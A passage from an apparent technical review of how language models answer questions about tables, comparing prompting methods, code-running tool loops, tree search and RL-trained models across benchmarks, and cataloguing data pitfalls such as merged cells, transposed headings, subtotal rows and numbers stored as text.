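| TabSQLify | – | – | 64.7 / 79.5 | 57.0 / 78.7 | 55.8 / 70.7 |
| ProgramTab | – | – | 70.3 / 85.9 | 76.0 / 89.6 | 75.5 / 86.8 |

(Cheng and colleagues reported 64.6% for Binder with Codex on WikiTableQuestions, but they had adjusted the scoring to accept answers such as 1 for "yes". The 61.9% uses the official scoring.)

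Binder and Dater were less accurate on WikiTableQuestions when researchers replaced Codex with other models. Chain-of-Table and TabSQLify both scored lower on that benchmark with GPT-4o-mini than with GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model. On TabFact, the newer models improved the accuracy of Chain-of-Table but not of TabSQLify.

ProgramTab clearly improved with newer models, but that doesn't show how much its stages add. Guo and colleagues give no plain CoT score for GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B. With CoT alone, GPT-4.1-mini, a later model, scored about the same in the TabTracer tests as ProgramTab's 76.0%. With GPT-4o-mini, ProgramTab beat H-STAR, another method that combines SQL with reasoning in words, by only 1.1 points on WikiTableQuestions and 0.2 points (about four claims) on TabFact.

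Cao and Liu test more directly whether shrinking the table helps. Their system selects rows and columns, describes the smaller table in words, and reasons in words or code. It scored 78.1% on WikiTableQuestions with GPT-4o-mini. Using the full table lowered the score by only 1.7 points, while removing reasoning in words lowered it by 4.3.

The system can also restore columns if the smaller table lacks the information it needs. Without this safeguard, accuracy fell by 2.6 points, to below what it was with the full table. The difference is too small to be sure of, and it went the other way on TabFact, but it illustrates the risk of removing columns, since even a very good model can't answer from a column that is gone.

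TabTracer depends heavily on its column-selection tool. When Luo and colleagues removed it, accuracy on CRT fell from 70.5% to 52–53%. This drop does not show that the model needs a narrower table, because Qwen2.5-72B, one of the models they used, scored 61.8% on CRT with plain CoT and the whole table.

Shrinking a table helps most when it is too large for the model. On WikiTableQuestions tables of more than 4,000 tokens, GPT-3.5 scored 35.1% with CoT, 52.3% with TabSQLify and 68.0% with ProgramTab. But this version of GPT-3.5 could read only about 4,000 tokens, so the CoT prompt lost part of the table. Current models can read far longer inputs, so they would probably gain less. With PaLM 2, Chain-of-Table beat Dater by 10 points on tables of this size, but the reported percentages imply that there were only 78 questions, which makes the lead eight questions.

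### Why Chain-of-Table fell behind CoT

Luo and colleagues also ran Chain-of-Table in the four model configurations they used for CoT. It scored below CoT in all four on WikiTableQuestions, and also on TabFact and CRT. With GPT-4.1-mini, it scored 62.4% on WikiTableQuestions, lower than even direct prompting.

The next table shows Chain-of-Table's score minus CoT's on WikiTableQuestions, in percentage points. The last column is estimated by subtracting the numerical questions from the full set.

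| Model | Chain-of-Table score | All questions | Numerical answers | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 62.4% | −13.4 | −25.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.3% | −4.4 | −8.5 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 49.2% | −5.0 | −8.4 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 75.4% | −0.1 | −2.6 | +2.6 |

Nearly all of the loss was on numerical questions, plausibly because of the method's design. None of its five operations adds, subtracts or averages, and in the original version, the final call asks for the answer without any written steps. If the question needs a total, the model has to work it out internally, as in direct prompting. CoT and thinking modes both let the model write out the calculation, which would explain why the loss almost disappeared when Qwen3-32B had thinking on. Cao and Liu explain the weak GPT-4o-mini results similarly, saying that the older methods rely on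 symbolic operations to build smaller tables and make too little use of the model's ability to reason in words.

This explanation doesn't account for every result. A stronger model with the same five operations should do at least as well as a weaker one, yet Chain-of-Table fell from 59.9% with GPT-3.5 to 55.6% with GPT-4o-mini. Dater's 43.5% with Llama 3.1 70B is even harder to blame on a lack of operations. A more likely cause in these cases is that the prompts and examples were written for earlier models and transferred poorly. Chain-of-Table also extracts each operation's arguments by matching the reply against a fixed pattern, so a newer model could choose the right rows but phrase its reply in a way the program can't read.

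The replications also have weaknesses. Luo and colleagues didn't test quite the same method, because they retrained "operation classifiers" for Chain-of-Table, while the original used only prompting. Some of their totals also disagree with their own breakdown by table size. On CRT, they report 46.8% for Qwen3-32B with thinking on, but the breakdown works out to about 62%, level with CoT. On WikiTableQuestions, the discrepancies are too small to put Chain-of-Table ahead. Guo and colleagues' tables also show low scores for older methods, but their GPT-4o-mini and Llama figures match Cao and Liu's almost digit for digit. They probably come from the same runs, so they don't independently confirm Cao and Liu's results.

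Table-Critic uses the same operations as Chain-of-Table but adds up to three rounds in which models criticise and revise the work. In Luo and colleagues' tests, it beat CoT on WikiTableQuestions in all four cases, by 1 point with Qwen2.5-72B and by 5 to 29 points in the others. Step-by-step table operations can therefore work with newer models. The extra rounds might help by correcting bad operations or by letting the model reason more in words. Running Chain-of-Table with CoT in its final call, and counting the replies that the program fails to read, would help distinguish a restrictive design from poor transfer.

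## What changes when the model can run code, read the result and try again?

Chain-of-Table limits the model to five operations, but most tool loops let it write any code. It can then repair programs that crash and adapt its code to the way the values are written. In the two table systems tested with different call limits, a single call achieved most of the accuracy. The loop is much less effective at correcting code that runs but answers the wrong question. In a September 2026 test, six leading models with a Python tool got most questions about hidden relationships in a table wrong.

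### How the loop works

Jiang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Table Question Answering with Accessible LLMs*, work through a table of ships in New Zealand ports. The question is which ship in Auckland was the fastest, in knots. The table has no speed column, but a column headed "propulsion" has cells such as "329 bhp diesel, 10 knots (19 km/h)". The loop takes four rounds:

1. The model writes a SQL query for the names and propulsion of the Auckland ships. The result includes the Hipi, the Manawanui I and the Meola.
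2. It writes Python to pull out the number between the comma and the word "knots", which gives 8, 10 and 9.
3. It writes another SQL query, which sorts the ships by speed and returns the name at the top.
4. It reads that name and answers "Manawanui I".

The main line of Python in the second round is short:

```python
DF['knots'] = DF['propulsion'].str.extract(r', (.*?) knots').astype(float)
```

The last part, `astype(float)`, turns the extracted text into numbers. Without it, the program would still run, but it would sort the speeds as text, comparing them one character at a time. The order from high to low would be 9, 8, 10, so the program would return the Meola. A model that printed the whole sorted list could spot the problem, but one that printed only the top row would get a plausible ship's name and probably accept it.

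How much a loop can repair depends on whether the output gives the model a reason to look again:

| Problem | What the model sees | Can it recover? |
|---|---|---|
| A misspelt column name | An error message | Usually, because the message names the column |
| Dollar signs in a column of numbers | An error message or a strange total | Yes, if it looks at some of the cells |
| No cell that is exactly "kansas state" | An empty table | Yes, if it lists the values in the column |
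| Numbers sorted as text | A plausible wrong row | Only if it looks at more than the top row |
| A misunderstood question | A plausible wrong result | Rarely, because nothing looks wrong |

### How much the first result adds

Zhang, Henkel and colleagues (2023), in *ReAcTable*, built an early loop of this kind. In each round, Codex could write SQL, write Python or answer the question. The prompt grew to include every program and the table it produced. For comparison, Codex also wrote all of its code in one go, and the output of that code was the answer. (Zhang and colleagues call this version "Codex-CoT", but it is a form of PoT.)

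| Method | WikiTableQuestions | TabFact |
|---|---|---|
| All the code at once | 49.4% | 71.1% |
| Loop | 65.8% | 83.1% |
| Loop with self-consistency | 68.0% | 86.1% |

Zhang and colleagues' test of shorter loops suggests that most of the gain comes from the first program, although they attribute it mainly to refining the table over several rounds. With self-consistency, the system scored 49.2% on WikiTableQuestions when Codex had to answer without code, 65.1% with one program, 67.3% with up to two, and 68.0% with no limit. When there was no limit, Codex wrote exactly one program for about 80% of the questions.

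Most of the benefit therefore came from letting the model read one result and write the answer itself. This may have helped it pick the right cell from a small table or put the answer in the expected form. Further refining the table added only about 3 points.

Very little of the gain can have come from Codex correcting its own mistakes, because ReAcTable handled errors by fixed rules. If a query used a column missing from the latest table, ReAcTable tried the same query on earlier tables. If a Python module was missing, it installed the module. After any other error, it added "Answer:" to the prompt, which made Codex answer without retrying the code.

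Zhang and colleagues' main example is the top-ten version of the cycle race, in which Italy and Spain tie. Codex's last query returns only the first row, Italy, so the model is never shown the tie. Without Python, Codex answered "Spain", which Zhang and colleagues treat as a mistake.

ReAcTable has not worked well with newer models. Luo and colleagues tested it against CoT on three test sets with four model configurations, and it scored lower in 10 of the 12 comparisons. With GPT-4.1-mini, it scored 49.4% on WikiTableQuestions, while CoT scored 75.8%. Both exceptions were for Qwen3-32B with thinking off, and the form of that model's answers may have lowered its CoT scores. In one example from the paper, the model stalled before writing any code.

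Jiang, Wei and colleagues also report that ReAcTable loses a lot of accuracy with open models. They blame its long prompts, which mix instructions, worked examples and the record of earlier rounds. Their own system, Orchestra, uses one copy of the model to decide what to find out next, another to write the code, and a third to answer from a tidied record without the worked examples. With Qwen2.5-14B, Orchestra scored 72.1% on WikiTableQuestions, 11.4 points higher than the best earlier system using the same model. Access to SQL and Python was much the same, so a badly designed loop can evidently keep a capable model from performing well.

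### Fixed functions for tables, databases and knowledge graphs

Instead of letting the model write code, a system can offer it a few ready-made functions. The model then only has to choose what to ask for. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *StructGPT*, did this for three kinds of structured data:

| Data | What the functions return |
|---|---|
| Table | The column names; the contents of chosen columns; a smaller table of chosen rows and columns |
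| Database | The names of all tables and columns; the columns and links of chosen tables |
| Knowledge graph | The relations attached to an entity; the facts that involve chosen relations |

For a question about the novelist Harper Lee's schooling, the first function lists her relations in a knowledge graph (the kinds of link to other entities, such as birthplace, residence and education). The model chooses education, the second function fetches the matching facts, and the model picks out Monroe County High School. If the answer is more than one link away, the model repeats the process from the entity it has just reached.

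With these functions, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 61.2% to 72.6% on WebQuestionsSP, a set of questions about a large general knowledge graph. On MetaQA, which is about films, it rose from 61.9% to 94.2% for questions that required following one link in the graph, from 31.0% to 93.9% for two links and from 43.2% to 80.2% for three. The baseline had no access to the graph and had to answer from memory, so these gains show the value of having the data but can't show how much the loop helped.

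The comparisons on tables and databases are fairer, because the baseline's prompt included the table or the schema. The functions added 5.1 points on WikiTableQuestions, 4.2 on TabFact and 4.7 on the text-to-SQL set Spider. With the older model text-davinci-003, they lowered the TabFact score by 4.2 points. The gains on tables may be modest partly because the functions only read data, so the model still had to count or add up the rows itself.

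Jiang, Zhou and colleagues also examined 100 wrong answers from each of three datasets. On WebQuestionsSP, 74% were selection errors, where the model failed to pick the relevant information, sometimes from thousands of relations. On Spider, 62% were reasoning errors, where the model had the right tables and columns but wrote the wrong query. An early mistake does more harm on a graph, because the model never sees the facts along the paths it didn't follow. Both models are long out of date, and so are their scores, but a large graph still can't fit in a prompt, so some form of step-by-step lookup is hard to avoid.

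### Choosing among 22 tools

A model with more tools can make more kinds of mistakes. Ferguson, Bundy and Nuamah (2025), in *Exploring the Meta-level Reasoning of Large Language Models*, gave eight models 13 tools for arithmetic, seven for looking up World Bank data, one for writing down thoughts and one for giving the final answer. One question is which country in Western Europe had the highest secondary school enrolment in 2017. To answer it, the model has to search for the right statistic, get its code, get the countries' codes, look up each country's value and find the maximum.

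For each question, the researchers listed the calls that a sound solution needs. They could then measure how many of those calls a model made, and how many of its calls were on the list. These are the results for five of the models on 400 questions:

| Model | Correct answers | Needed calls it made | Its calls that were needed | Runs with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 84% | 81% | 90% | 34% |
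| Mistral Small 3.1 | 77% | 88% | 88% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 81% | 79% | 53% |
| Qwen3 4B | 60% | 66% | 76% | 67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39% | 28% | 33% | 34% |

Error messages were a poor guide to accuracy. Models often guessed the name of a statistic, got an error message, and only then used the search tool. This wasted a call but did no other harm. Five of the eight models used the messages well and were about as accurate in runs with an error as in runs without one. When Ferguson and colleagues added three examples of how to use each tool, the share of GPT-4.1 mini's runs with an error fell from 53% to 36%, but its accuracy stayed at 70%.

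Llama 3.3 had a more serious problem. It invented codes for statistics and used them in one lookup after another. None of the models made up the data values themselves, though, and always used the lookup tool. (A missing call wasn't always a mistake either, because models sometimes did a simple sum without a tool.)

### Searching over versions of the table

A simple loop only moves forward, so a model that drops a column in the first round and needs it in the third may try to work around the loss instead of going back. Luo and colleagues' TabTracer saves every version of the table so that it can return to an earlier one. The versions form a tree, with the original table at the root and a tool call on each branch. The model's three tools select columns, filter rows, and write and run Python.

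Each cycle has four steps:

1. **Select.** The system picks a saved table to continue from.
2. **Expand.** The model proposes up to three tool calls. The system runs the first that passes some basic checks, such as whether the columns exist, and discards the result if the table hasn't changed.
3. **Reflect.** The model rates the new table from 0 to 10 for how well it serves the question, and says whether the question is solved. The system rescales the rating to between 0 and 1.
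4. **Back up.** The system adds the rating to the running average of every table on the path back to the root.

Selection uses a standard formula called UCB1, which balances promising tables against neglected ones:

score = V + C × √(ln(N + 1) / n)

Here V is a table's average rating, n is how often the search has visited that table, N is how often the search has visited the table one step above, and C sets how much to favour exploring. Suppose C is 1 and the search has visited the original table four times. One branch has an average rating of 0.8 after three visits, so it scores 0.8 + 0.73 = 1.53. Another has an average rating of 0.5 after one visit, so it scores 0.5 + 1.27 = 1.77. The search tries the second branch next, despite its lower rating.

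TabTracer scored 81.3% to 85.0% on WikiTableQuestions with the four model configurations, while CoT scored 54.1% to 76.7%. On the harder CRT set, TabTracer scored 70.5% to 71.6% and CoT scored 47.0% to 62.0%. TabTracer also beat Table-Critic, which revises its work in rounds without a tree, by 1 to 4 points on WikiTableQuestions and 5 to 8 on CRT.

It is unclear how much of this comes from the tree. Luo and colleagues removed each tool in turn but never tested the same tools without the search. Between 64% and 88% of questions took three cycles or fewer, which leaves little room for branching. In ReAcTable, Zhang and colleagues tried a simpler tree that follows every branch and takes the most frequent answer. It scored 66.4% on WikiTableQuestions, below the 68.0% from running the whole loop several times and voting.

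Exact calculation doesn't explain much of the gain either, since removing the Python tool lowered accuracy on CRT by only 2 to 4 points. The remaining possible causes are the narrower tables, the checks on each call and the ratings.

TabTracer's tools almost never crashed, unlike GPT-4-Turbo's programs on TableBench. Even the tool that writes Python ran without error on the first attempt at least 99.7% of the time. But many of the calls that ran didn't help. With Qwen2.5-72B on WikiTableQuestions, only 27.6% of first attempts at filtering rows ended up on the branch that the search kept. With newer models and simple tools, repairing crashes is therefore a small part of what the loop is for. It is harder to recognise a step that ran but didn't help, and TabTracer uses the same model to propose a step and to judge it.

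### Training a small model to use the loop

Another approach is to train the model on the loop itself. *TableMind* (Jiang, Mao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B in two stages. In the first, supervised learning, the model learned to imitate 200 worked solutions from a stronger model, selected for reaching the right answer. Each solution included a plan, Python code, the code's real output and a comment on what to do next.

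In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model made eight attempts at each question and learned from their rewards. An attempt earned one point for the right format and one for the right answer. It also earned a smaller reward for using the tool. If at least one call succeeded, this came to

e^(−0.05s) × (0.5 − 0.01n²)

where s is the number of training steps so far and n is the number of rounds with a tool call. At the start, a solution with one round earned 0.49 and a solution with three earned 0.41, so the model had a reason to use the tool but not to overuse it. By step 60, the first factor had shrunk to 0.05 and the correct answer was nearly all that counted.

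The method also gave extra weight to cases where the model was more confident in a worse attempt than in a better one.

| Training | WikiTableQuestions | TabMWP | TabFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning only | 55.4% | 68.4% | 77.2% |
| Both stages | 76.8% | 99.3% | 91.9% |

During the second stage, the share of the model's programs that ran and gave the expected result rose from about 60% to nearly 90%. The model also came to use the tool on almost every question. But this stage trained it on 8,000 questions from the same three test collections, so it may also have learned their style of question and answer. It scored 72.0% on HiTab and 42.0% on FinQA, two sets it hadn't trained on. These scores were 2.7 and 0.8 points higher than those of Table-R1, which reasons in words.

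Like ReAcTable, TableMind reached most of its accuracy with one round of tool use. It scored 74.4% on WikiTableQuestions with a limit of one round, 76.8% with three and 75.7% with five. Jiang, Mao and colleagues suggest that extra rounds can add redundant steps or carry an error forward.

*TableMind* leaves the most important baseline, Qwen3-8B before training, out of its main comparison. In the *ReasonTabQA* tests, that model scored 76.9% on WikiTableQuestions and 75.4% on HiTab with its reasoning mode on, apparently by writing code. TableMind's results are no better, though scoring rules may differ between the two studies. The training clearly improved on the first stage, but it may have added little to what Qwen3-8B could already do.

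### Is it the tool or the training?

To find out what the tool contributes, researchers need to take it away without changing anything else. *TableMind*'s experiments remove parts of the training, but none trains the same model on the same questions without the tool. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026), a study of models that work with images and text, describes three controls that would suit tables just as well:

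- **Forbid the tool.** A model that learned with tools answers in text only. Any drop in accuracy shows how much it depends on access to the tool.
- **Train without the tool.** Another model learns from the same pool of data but never sees a tool call. If it does as well, the first model's gains came from the training data.
- **Blank out the result.** The model writes its code as usual but receives an empty result. If accuracy holds up, writing the code was what helped, and running it added nothing.

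*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment similar to the third control, but on problems without tables. After a model had solved one step with code, its program and the output stayed in the prompt, but it could not run anything else. It could attempt the next step and revise its answer up to three times. Revising helped little without execution, which agrees with the poor results for simulated code on tables. When the models could run code, a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model often needed only one call late in the sequence, while a 4-billion-parameter one needed several rounds of correction.

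Ferguson and colleagues tested models on tabular data with and without the 13 arithmetic tools. Without them, the models could still find every value with the lookup tools but had to do the arithmetic in words. Accuracy fell by 10 points for Qwen3 32B, and other models also did substantially worse. These are small models from 2024 and 2025, and the loss might well be smaller with current ones.

The benefit can be much larger when a problem requires searching through many combinations. On the 329 puzzles in *MathConstraint* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 18.5% without tools and 70.5% with Python. Other models gained less, and the ranking of the models changed. Few table questions resemble these puzzles, so a gain of 52 points would be surprising for ordinary lookups and totals. An interpreter also shortened some open models' responses on *TopBench* (2026), which asks for predictions from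 tables. Without a tool, these models wrote long justifications for rough estimates.

### When the code runs but the analysis is wrong

Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026) built *SLEUTHBENCH*, the most demanding recent test of models with a Python tool. They cut six public datasets, on subjects such as housing, traffic and bike rentals, to 1,000 rows each and planted a pattern in the data, so a model could not answer the question just by remembering the original dataset. A separate program checked that the pattern was detectable and calculated the right answer.

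The test pairs datasets with question types in 70 combinations. Each question is worded once in data science terms and once in everyday business terms, so each model answers 140 questions. Some are about data quality, such as which column marks the faulty rows or which label really means "missing". Others are about how columns affect an outcome, such as which one has a "sweet spot" where the outcome peaks, or which two matter only in combination.

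Six models could run Python on the table, read the output and errors, and try again. The last column shows their scores on the second kind of question when they also had a set of ready-made analyses.

| Model | Data quality | Effects of columns | All questions | Effects of columns, with ready-made analyses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 71.9% | 80.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85.5% | 51.6% | 70.0% | 82.8% |
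| Claude Fable 5 | 85.5% | 45.3% | 67.1% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.9% | 34.4% | 60.7% | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.2% | 29.7% | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.6% | 18.8% | 50.7% | 53.1% |
| All six | 83.8% | 41.9% | 64.6% | 68.0% |

All six models were good at finding faults in the data, but they differed greatly on the effects of columns. Newer versions have since replaced some of the models, and the gap between Sol and Sonnet 5 suggests that this second ability can improve quickly.

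GPT-5.6 Luna could run code but still misidentified which two columns had the strongest joint effect on traffic. The researchers had raised traffic when exactly one of month and temperature was above its median, and lowered it otherwise. Neither column looks important alone because the two effects largely cancel out. Luna compared pairs of columns using several measures, but chose weather description and month instead of month and temperature.

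That pair has 28 × 12 = 336 possible combinations for only 1,000 rows, or about three rows each. With so few rows, chance differences can look like a strong pattern, and one of the measures Luna used doesn't correct for this. Jia and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation. Python calculated the measure as specified, and the output didn't show that it was unsuitable.

The ready-made analyses were summaries and charts in data form, including a fitted model of how each column and pair of columns affects the outcome. Jia and colleagues computed them from the same table the models already had. The analyses raised accuracy on the effects of columns from 41.9% to 68.0% and left accuracy on data quality almost unchanged, at 84.0%. The models had therefore lacked a suitable choice of analysis. The size of the gain may not carry over to other work, because the fitted model estimates single-column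 and two-column effects, which are the kinds the researchers had planted.

Some of the questions were also vague. Three question types share the business wording "Which pairs of features behave unexpectedly when considered together?", although each is about a different kind of pattern. With Python alone, the models correctly answered 32.8% of the business questions about the effects of columns, compared with 51.0% of the same questions in data-science terms. The ready-made analyses raised these scores to 65.1% and 70.8%, narrowing the gap. The business questions were evidently answerable, but the models had to work out what to test, and error messages couldn't help with that.

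## Which tables and questions still cause errors?

Models still make errors on tables that are long, irregular or spread over several files. The hardest questions combine several conditions or leave one unstated. In two 2026 tests, the best models wrongly answered about half of the questions on government data and a third of those on industrial data.

### What each method can and can't see

A model that reads the serialised table has access to every cell, including stray footnotes and rows labelled "Total". But its accuracy falls as the table grows, and a table with 200,000 rows won't fit in a prompt. A program can easily process a table that size, but the model may have to write it after seeing only the column names and the first ten rows. If the date format changes in row 5,000, the program may misread or skip the dates it doesn't expect.

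In *Rethinking Tabular Data Understanding with Large Language Models*, Liu, Wang and Chen (2023) compared CoT with a Python tool loop of up to five rounds, using GPT-3.5 on 837 questions from WikiTableQuestions. CoT scored 59.5% and the tool loop scored 55.9%. They then read 50 wrong answers from each method. Misreading the table caused 42% of the CoT errors, and faulty code caused 38% of the tool-loop errors, typically because of a small detail in the data.

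The two methods also failed on different questions. Voting over ten CoT answers gave 66.4% accuracy and voting over ten tool-loop answers gave 61.4%, but voting over five of each gave 73.1%.

| Property | Typical error when reading the table | Typical error when writing code |
|---|---|---|
| Many rows | Skips or miscounts rows | Assumes unseen rows look like the sample |
| Layered headers, merged cells | Attaches a value to the wrong header | Finds blank cells or unexpected column names |
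| Headings down the side | Some confusion | Asks for columns that don't exist |
| Several tables | Runs out of space in the prompt | Opens the wrong file |
| Inconsistent values | Few, since variants are easy to recognise | Misses variants and numbers stored as text |
| Subtotal rows | Sometimes counts them | Adds them in unless told not to |
| Ambiguous question | Picks one meaning | Picks one meaning |

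### Long tables

*TeleTables* tested 20 models on 500 multiple-choice questions about tables from mobile network standards, which the models read as text, without tools. The best model, Qwen3-32B, answered every question correctly on tables of up to five rows and four columns, but scored 88% on tables with more than 20 rows or eight columns. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a much weaker model, fell from just under 80% on the simplest tables to 27% on the most complex.

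These tables are still small, averaging about 1,200 tokens in HTML. *TableReasoner* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used DataBench, a test with 522 questions about 15 real tables, five of which average 1.5 million cells. DataBench also has a version that keeps only the first 20 rows of each table, so results on long and short tables can be compared directly.

| Model | Reading, full table | Reading, 20 rows | Code, full table | Code, 20 rows |
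|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.6% | 56.3% | 85.4% | 83.7% |
| Mistral-Large | 34.5% | 48.9% | 85.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 38.1% | 48.9% | 77.4% | 77.6% |

Cutting the tables to 20 rows raised the reading method's score by 11 to 15 points and made almost no difference to the code method's. The comparison is partly unfair, though, because the reading prompt asked for the answer before the explanation, so it was direct prompting. That probably explains much of why GPT-4o got nearly half the questions wrong even on 20-row tables.

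Xiong and colleagues' own system gives the model a description of the table instead of the table itself. It lists each column's data type, a summary such as the minimum, maximum and median, and a sentence on what the column means. It also includes a few randomly chosen rows. The description's length depends on the number of columns, so it's about as long for a million rows as for a hundred. The system then picks out the relevant columns, splits the question into parts and writes code.

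With Qwen2.5-32B, this scored 89.9% on the full tables and 89.7% on the 20-row tables. Replacing the description with the table text lowered the scores to 84.5% and 87.7%. That change also removed the step that picks out relevant columns, which added 2.3 points on the full tables and 1.3 on the 20-row tables. The description itself may therefore have added about 3 points on the full tables and under 1 on the 20-row tables.

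Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues (2026) got a similar result on much harder questions in *Data Analysis in the Wild*. They collected 178 datasets from government websites, which average 210,000 rows and have up to 11.9 million. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote code after seeing the first ten rows, it got 31.0% of the question sets right. Showing it up to 200 rows, along with the column names and types, lowered this to 27.5%. Column summaries raised it to 36.0%. GPT-4o's scores moved in the same directions, but by only 1 or 2 points.

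So a model writing a program needs a summary of the whole column more than it needs extra rows, but a summary can still miss values. Hasegawa and colleagues listed every category in a column only if there were 20 or fewer, and otherwise took a random sample of 20. That sample could easily miss a spelling that occurs in three rows out of 200,000.

### Layered headers and merged cells

One of the tables in *TeleTables* compares six satellite scenarios, called A, B, C1, C2, D1 and D2. In the row for altitude, a single cell reading "35786 km" covers A and B, and another reading "600 km" covers the other four. Spreadsheet programs usually export a merged cell by putting its value in the first position and leaving the rest blank:

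```
Scenario,A,B,C1,C2,D1,D2
Satellite altitude,35786 km,,600 km,,,
```

A program that looks up the altitude for D1 now gets a missing value. It could fill each blank from the cell to its left, which works here, but in another row a blank may mean there is no data. HTML keeps the merged cell and avoids the problem.

Strong models lose little accuracy when they read such tables directly. Qwen3-32B scored 89.5% on tables where a cell spans several rows, compared with 91.2% overall. GPT-OSS-120B did nearly as well with Markdown (90.2%) as with HTML (91.4%). Two models did worse with an image of the table than with HTML, even though an image preserves the layout. Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell from 85.6% to 77.2%, and Gemma-27B from 81.0% to 53.8%.

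Models that have to write code seem to lose more accuracy. *ReasonTabQA* tested 29 models on 5,523 questions about 1,932 tables from 30 areas of industry, and each model wrote one Python program per question. The benchmark classes a table as simple if it is a single sheet with a plain header, medium if it has either several sheets or a complex header, and complex if it has both or comes as several separate tables.

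| Model | All tables | Simple | Medium | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.6% | 70.2% | 65.9% | 62.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.2% | 68.4% | 64.9% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.5% | 66.3% | 53.8% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 58.8% | 63.1% | 54.8% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 53.1% | 56.9% | 51.1% | 44.3% |

GPT-5.2, which *ReasonTabQA* lists among the models without reasoning, scored 19 points lower on complex tables than on simple ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored 8 points lower. The grouping combines headers with multiple sheets and files, so it can't show how much of the drop is due to headers alone.

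Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.3% on WikiTableQuestions in the same study, 21 points more than on the simple industrial tables. Layout can't account for most of that gap, and the most likely causes are messier values, harder questions and trouble opening the files.

### Headings down the side

Some tables have their headings in the first column. A Wikipedia table on the hurdler Marek Plawgo, for instance, has one column for each year and rows for competition, venue and position. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of this layout by transposing every table, which turns rows into columns. They also tried shuffling the rows.

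| Layout | CoT | Python tool loop |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.5% | 55.9% |
| Rows shuffled | 52.2% | 47.9% |
| Transposed | 51.1% | 12.5% |
| Both | 37.5% | 9.0% |

The tool loop nearly stopped working on transposed tables. By default, pandas treats the first row as the column names, so the columns in the Plawgo table are named "1999", "2000" and so on. A program that looks up the "Position" column won't find one. CoT lost only 8 points because the model could still identify "4th" and "1st" as positions.

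When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether a transposed table needed to be turned back, it answered yes only 32.5% of the time. When they showed it the first row and first column and asked which looked more like headings, it chose correctly for 94.8% of the transposed tables. Using these choices to turn tables back, and also sorting the rows, raised accuracy to 55.4% for the tool loop and 58.3% for CoT.

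Sorting also recovered most of the accuracy lost to shuffling, though it changed the right answer to a few questions, such as those asking for the last name on a list. These are 2023 results from a model that is now very old, and current models would surely notice such problems more often. But pandas still has the same default, and one short question is enough to have a model compare the first row with the first column.

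### Several tables

When there are several tables, the program must first open the right one. About 24% of the Gemini 3 Pro failures that *ReasonTabQA* examined involved a wrong or incomplete file path, mostly when the file names were long or there were several tables. If that share holds for all of the model's wrong answers, fixing the paths could raise its score of 67.6% by up to 8 points.

A tool loop would probably fix most of these failures, because the model would get the missing-file error and could try again, but the *ReasonTabQA* prompt allowed only one block of code.

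Opening the wrong file is harder to detect because the program still runs. The arrest records that Hasegawa and colleagues took from Indiana come in one file per quarter, with names such as `data9.csv` and `data37.csv`. Only the accompanying description shows that the first covers the third quarter of 2022 and the second the third quarter of 2015. A program that opens the wrong one will produce a plausible count for the wrong year. However, choosing the wrong table caused only 4.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors, even though more than a third of the datasets had several tables.

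### Inconsistent values and subtotal rows

Suppose a file gives the population of two districts, and the question is how many people live there altogether.

```
District,Sex,Population
North,Female,"1,040"
North,Male,980
North,Total,"2,020"
South,Female,870
South,Male,810
South,Total,"1,680"
```

The right answer is 3,700. A model that has seen only the column names might write this:

```python
import pandas as pd

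df = pd.read_csv("population.csv")
df["Population"] = pd.to_numeric(df["Population"], errors="coerce")
print(df["Population"].sum())
```

The code prints 2660.0. The commas make pandas treat the column as text, and `errors="coerce"` replaces any text it can't convert to a number with a blank. This removes both totals, which happens to help, but it also removes the count of 1,040 women in North.

A model that accounts for the commas would add `thousands=","` when loading the file. All six numbers load correctly, but the program prints 7400, double the right answer, because it counts everyone once by sex and again in the total. Neither version raises an error, and both results look plausible to someone who doesn't know the districts. To get 3,700, the program also has to leave out the rows marked "Total".

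Both mistakes are common in real data. Hasegawa and colleagues sorted the errors that Gemini 2.5 Flash still made when it had an agent to repair crashed code and review suspicious output. The largest group, at 32.4%, came from missing a filter the question didn't spell out, such as excluding totals. Another 23.2% came from converting data wrongly, including numbers with commas and day-first dates. The review step was meant to catch problems such as empty charts and missing results, so a doubled total would easily pass it.

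Liu and colleagues print several cases of the same kind:

- Asked in how many seasons a motorcycle racer won at least ten races, the program answered 1. He never won that many in a season, but the "Total" row shows 16 wins. The prompt had specifically warned about total rows.
- Asked how often the Cowboys won their conference in the 1970s, the program counted cells equal to "Dallas Cowboys" and found 3. The answer is 5, because two of the cells say "Dallas Cowboys†".
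- Asked how many Linux distributions support a type of processor, the program answered 30 instead of 29. It had counted a header row that the table repeats partway down.

A model reading the table would probably recognise "Dallas Cowboys†" as the Dallas Cowboys. It can still mistake a total row for an ordinary entry, as GPT-3 did in 2022 when it counted "world" as a country, but the label is at least in its input.

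*ReasonTabQA* describes `errors="coerce"` as a sign of better code because it keeps a program running when a column of numbers contains a cell such as "8.3J%". That's true for one damaged cell, but in the population example the setting hid the problem, and an error message would have been more useful. Printing the number of cells that became blank would alert the model to the problem while keeping the program running.

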